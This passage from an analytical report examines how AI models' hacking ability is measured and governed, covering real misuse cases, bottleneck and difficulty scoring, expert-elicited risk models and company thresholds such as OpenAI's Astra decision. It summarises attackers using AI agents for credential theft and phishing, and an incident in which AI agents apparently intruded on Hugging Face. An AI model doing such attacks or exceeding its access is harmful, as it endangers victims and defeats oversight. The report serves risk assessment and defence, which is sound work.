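Attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates show how much a model can contribute. One affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In another operation, an affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also describes an intrusion that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's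 cloud systems in roughly three hours.

These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos-class models. Lee and Brumley tested models from the three weaker families on ExploitBench, and none got beyond V8's protective boundary. Measuring danger by completed browser exploits would have given all three families a score of zero.

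Attackers can also get in without an exploit by deceiving people. GTG-20006 used AI to research and register web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for victims who responded. It took mail records from at least eight organisations this way. With stolen credentials for a remote-access system, it also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Cyber ranges such as The Last Ones would miss the first part of these attacks because the model starts with access to the network, and exploit tests would miss nearly all of the steps.

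The scale of this harm does not show how much AI contributed. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the criminal market for stolen access existed before AI. The company tries to judge uplift from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparable group of criminals working without a model. The speed of the thefts makes a large contribution from AI plausible, but measuring it would require a randomised trial, which nobody can run on real victims.

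### Attacks and failures missing from the reports

Each AI company sees only part of how attackers use AI. Anthropic says that it can observe only the use of Claude, so it might see just a fragment of an attack that also used other models. Google identified the AI-built login exploit from the style of its code, although it doesn't think the criminals used Gemini. If the criminals had cleaned up the comments in the code, Google might have found little to notice. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company can see their requests.

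The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to match a victim's logs of an attack with a developer's records of its models. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI had the models' records but did not connect them to the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the agents had belonged to a criminal group, the model might never have been identified.

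Failed attacks are even less visible. If a criminal's model gets stuck after reconnaissance, there is no victim to report the attempt, and the companies have little reason to write about it. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are among the most notable it has found and are not typical misuse. The report does include one failure, in which GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without success. Without a count of such failures, nobody can calculate how often a partial result in a real attack leads to a complete one. Undetected successes are also missing, so the published cases could make AI look either more or less effective than it is.

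The reports are also weak evidence about how much skill an attacker still needs. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, which fits that conclusion, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

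## Risk models and company thresholds built on partial results

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can see what attackers will do with it, so they judge its risk largely from tests. Researchers have tried to make that judgement less arbitrary by estimating what each stage of an attack costs, how hard it is, or how likely it is to succeed. The companies' own thresholds are simpler. Most depend on whether a model can do a whole job, so it is unclear how companies should treat a model that can do only half of one.

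### The search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for demanding stages of an attack. On this view, a test score matters most when it concerns a bottleneck, a stage that holds attackers back because it takes so many resources.

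To find the bottlenecks, the researchers used a Google catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, and records of past incidents. They chose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, secretly intercepting traffic, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on weak websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting). Ten of Google's security experts then estimated what it would cost a Google expert of median skill to repeat 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

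| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These estimates are a good reason to give more weight to progress at some stages than at others. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making installation free would save only 3%. A plain count of completed stages would give weaponization and installation equal credit.

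The argument assumes that cost is what stops attackers. A Google expert can get through any of these stages with enough time and money, but a novice may be unable to do some of them at any price. A cheap stage can also be where most attacks fail, and evading detection may be one example. The team chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so they are a poor guide to ordinary crime. One case can also dominate an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the final stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The 12,000 attempts show where attackers tried to use AI, which may not be where it helped them.

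The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking tasks aimed at the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

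These scores are now badly out of date, and each attempt allowed only 30 commands. But the scores still show how the bottleneck analysis can change the interpretation of a partial result. The model was best at avoiding detection, which the team considered most relevant to installation and to command and control. Those stages together made up only about 10% of the cost of an attack. The 30% score on malware development may have mattered more, since it concerned the most expensive stage.

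The industry has partly adopted this approach. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than existing tools at five tasks. Four are parts of an attack: planning, discovering zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and gaining higher privileges. The fifth is a whole attack, which the model carries out on its own against a hardened target.

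### SOLVE and SOLVE+

Irregular compares tasks by difficulty instead of cost. Its SOLVE score, introduced in 2025, rates a hacking task from 0 to 10. Someone who knows the solution rates how hard it is to understand the code, find the flaw and build the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The overall score is close to the highest of these four ratings, because a person who can't do the hardest part can't solve the task.

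Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one task. The scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a task and 72% in first-solve times, both on logarithmic scales. Those two contest measures explained 88% of each other's variation, so SOLVE came fairly close to the best one could expect. But 16 selected tasks are a small test, and Irregular describes SOLVE as only comparable to the organisers' own difficulty labels. Unlike those labels, SOLVE also shows which part of a task is hard.

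SOLVE+ extends the method to a whole attack and rates six capabilities:

- Vulnerability research: finding flaws.
- Exploit development: turning flaws into working exploits.
- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance: learning what the attack requires about the target.
- Operational security: avoiding detection.
- Social engineering: deceiving people.
- Planning, orchestration and operational diversity: holding a long operation together.

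Evaluators rate the first five at each step, before they test any model. If $c_1$ to $c_5$ are those ratings, the score for a step is

$$s = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{c_i} - 4\right).$$

They rate planning once for the whole attack. With a planning score of $o$ and $m$ steps, the total is

$$\frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j} - (m-1)\right).$$

The exponentials make the hardest element count most. In Irregular's example, a step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2. An attack with nine steps at 3.0 and one at 8.0 would score 8.1 before planning is added. A model that completed only the nine easier steps would get 90% under a plain count of steps, although it had shown no ability above 3.0. Ten steps at 3.0 would score 5.3, so a long series of easy steps also raises an attack's difficulty score.

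The company's worked example is a ten-step simulation of an espionage group linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, and the whole attack scores 5.4, including 0.84 for planning. Each step alone falls in the band for newcomers (below 4.0), but the whole attack requires an experienced researcher. This is one explanation for why models that do well on separate tasks can still fail a full attack.

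The example only illustrates the formula, whereas the contest data tested SOLVE against human results. The ratings are still subjective, although the company uses scoring tables and peer review. A task's difficulty may also differ between people and models. Irregular sorts FrontierCyber tasks by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra also solved more of the hard tasks (39%) than the medium ones (30%). Some of these tasks depend on an undiscovered flaw, and SOLVE cannot be used to rate them because the rater has to know the solution.

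Irregular also suggests using SOLVE+ to estimate uplift, arguing that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. This is plausible when the model does the step itself, but less convincing when it only advises, since novices in the biology laboratory trial showed no clear gain from using models with strong test scores.

### Risk models based on expert estimates

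A difficulty score does not give the probability or the cost of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate both. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and calculated the expected damage per year as

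$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

They divided each attack into the ATT&CK tactics that it needs and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $s_i$ is success at tactic $i$, and $B$ is the hardest benchmark task that the AI model can solve. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which is a set of real flaws from bug bounty programmes. A partial result therefore enters the risk model as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed at a given stage if they had an AI that could solve that task.

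Nobody has measured these values, so the team asked experts to estimate them. It approached 43, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The study covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the stage probabilities. Their disagreement about those three quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.

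For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' stage probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two methods' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

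The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Small errors compound when factors are multiplied, so an expert who overestimated each of ten factors by 10% would overestimate the total by a factor of 2.6. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree and which stages need better tests.

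Two simplifications in the risk models matter especially for partial credit. The risk models have no partial success within a tactic, so stealing half the data counts as either success or failure. Using the hardest solved task to represent an AI model's ability also assumes that it can do the easier ones, which does not fit the FrontierCyber results. Cybench is nearly saturated, so the hardest task solved on it no longer separates the strongest models. SaferAI's earlier *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a simpler scenario with only three stage probabilities, along with the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

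#### Stage estimates and a measured success rate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison between estimated stage probabilities and a measured result. It multiplied the stage probabilities from the ransomware scenario to get an 8.4% chance of completing an attack. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed six of ten runs, or 60%.

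The two figures describe different attacks, so the gap between them does not show that the experts were wrong. The ransomware attackers have to break into a real company and deal with its defences, while a model on The Last Ones starts inside an undefended network and takes it over. Changing the two stages that seemed hardest on The Last Ones varied the estimate only from 5% to 12%. The comparison is a reason not to use stage probabilities from one kind of attack for another, and Anterola and colleagues treat the 8.4% only as a placeholder.

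They also estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. They chose most of the inputs themselves and left out any benefit to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, none of which requires a browser exploit. They say this share follows from their modelling choices, so it is not independent evidence that such crimes would dominate.

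### What the companies' thresholds count

Most companies define thresholds by what a model can do, because capability is easier to measure than risk. The table summarises some definitions the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026.

| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations |
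| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
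| Microsoft, Medium | Help a low-skilled attacker by partly automating separate tasks, such as planning, but not carrying out the attack |

Microsoft's Medium level is the only one in the table that a model could clearly reach through partial progress. OpenAI's definitions require end-to-end ability, either to carry out a whole attack on a target or to produce a working exploit, which is an intermediate stage of most attacks. A model could therefore qualify as Critical without moving through a network. Producing thousands of crashes but no exploits would not qualify under either form.

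Some companies have set thresholds that count partial help from a model. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this measure. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. Such measures can detect danger before a model can work alone, but small studies make them unreliable. The 2.2-fold speed-up among novices in RAND's trial was not statistically significant, but it would have exceeded OpenAI's old figure.

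The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several tests with other evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. This leaves companies considerable room for judgement, as OpenAI's decision about Astra shows.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* the next day. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

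OpenAI acted on a finding of "cannot rule out", which is weaker than "has reached". It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its use for dangerous actions. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in biology, where it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, as Anterola and colleagues note.

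Twenty-five days later, on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that test uses known flaws and the definition requires unknown ones. The expert-led tests came closer to the definition, because Astra built its exploit chain for a hardened browser from flaws it had found itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

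These results are strong evidence that Astra could get from an unknown flaw to a working exploit. They are weaker evidence that it could do so for "many" systems, as the definition requires, because the company described only one browser and one operating system and has not said how many would be enough. Irregular's outside tests support a large increase in ability but are less clear about whether Astra met the threshold. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the most difficult group and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

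Astra later completed UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which is relevant to the definition's second condition, though that network had no active defenders. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable because meeting either condition is enough, and treating a Critical model as High would probably do more harm than the opposite mistake.

OpenAI still planned to release Astra after the designation, but delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. It also planned to limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% could still matter because an attacker can try repeatedly, although OpenAI also uses monitoring outside the model.

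### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls a dangerous level of capability a Critical Capability Level. To get a warning before a model reaches it, Google sets a lower alert threshold based on test results, expert judgement and other information. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which should be large enough that a model does not pass the critical level before the next full assessment.

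Suppose Google assesses its models every six months and expects the best ones to improve by 20 points on a test in that time. An alert threshold 25 points below the critical level would usually give enough warning. If the rate of improvement doubled to 40 points, a model could go from just below the alert threshold to well above the critical level between assessments. Google therefore allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold when progress speeds up.

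An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which may include stronger safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead change the alert threshold. Changing the threshold is sensible when a test is too easy, but Google could also respond to repeated alerts by moving the threshold instead of strengthening its safeguards. Outsiders could judge such changes better if Google published the old and new thresholds with its reasons.

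According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's disclosure, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. This fits its partial success on ExploitBench. The alert gave Google a reason to examine the model more closely without assuming it could already finish an attack.

### Anthropic's approach without a cyber threshold

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability extensively but has no formal cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. An earlier version named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger and said the exact threshold was unclear. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), confirms that cyberattacks were still not among the policy's four threat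 models in August, although cyber test results strongly influenced the risk report's other conclusions.

Anthropic decides separately who gets access to a model. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that the policy did not require this. Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk hacking tasks. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

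Anterola and colleagues criticise Anthropic's lack of a threshold by comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme, while Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones without triggering any formal requirement at Anthropic. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5. A company can make a cautious decision without a threshold, but having one makes its next decision easier to predict and check, particularly if commercial pressure grows.

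### False alarms and late warnings

Companies that count partial results will get false alarms. On ExploitBench, all nine models would have crossed a threshold set at triggering a flaw, including those that never gained any control of the browser engine. Strong safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt legitimate security work, and a company that imposed such protections every time a model caused a crash would slow down people who find and fix flaws.

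False alarms can also make people take later warnings less seriously. A completed attack is harder to dismiss, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model has a success rate above zero on The Last Ones. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but one success in ten runs already meets that condition. A model that succeeds only occasionally can also fail all ten runs and pass as safe.

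The case for acting earlier is that safeguards take time to build, and complete exploits have tended to follow partial ones within months. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, and by early August it could not rule out a Critical rating. A developer that starts designing safeguards only after a model completes an attack may already be running that model internally, which the Hugging Face incident showed can be dangerous even before release.

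A developer can delay a release until the safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's release. This works well for a closed model that the developer can keep contained. It works much less well for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies if better tools or larger token budgets later reveal more ability. Delay also does little for outside organisations, which may need months to update old systems and cannot hold back another company's model.

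The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm requires the company to do. If the harm from being unprepared would be 20 times the burden of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile even if only one alarm in ten proves right. The same calculation would not justify withholding a useful model after every partial result, because that is a much greater burden. Google's alerts and OpenAI's response in August partly avoid this trade-off by starting with closer tests and tighter internal security, before the company decides on a release.
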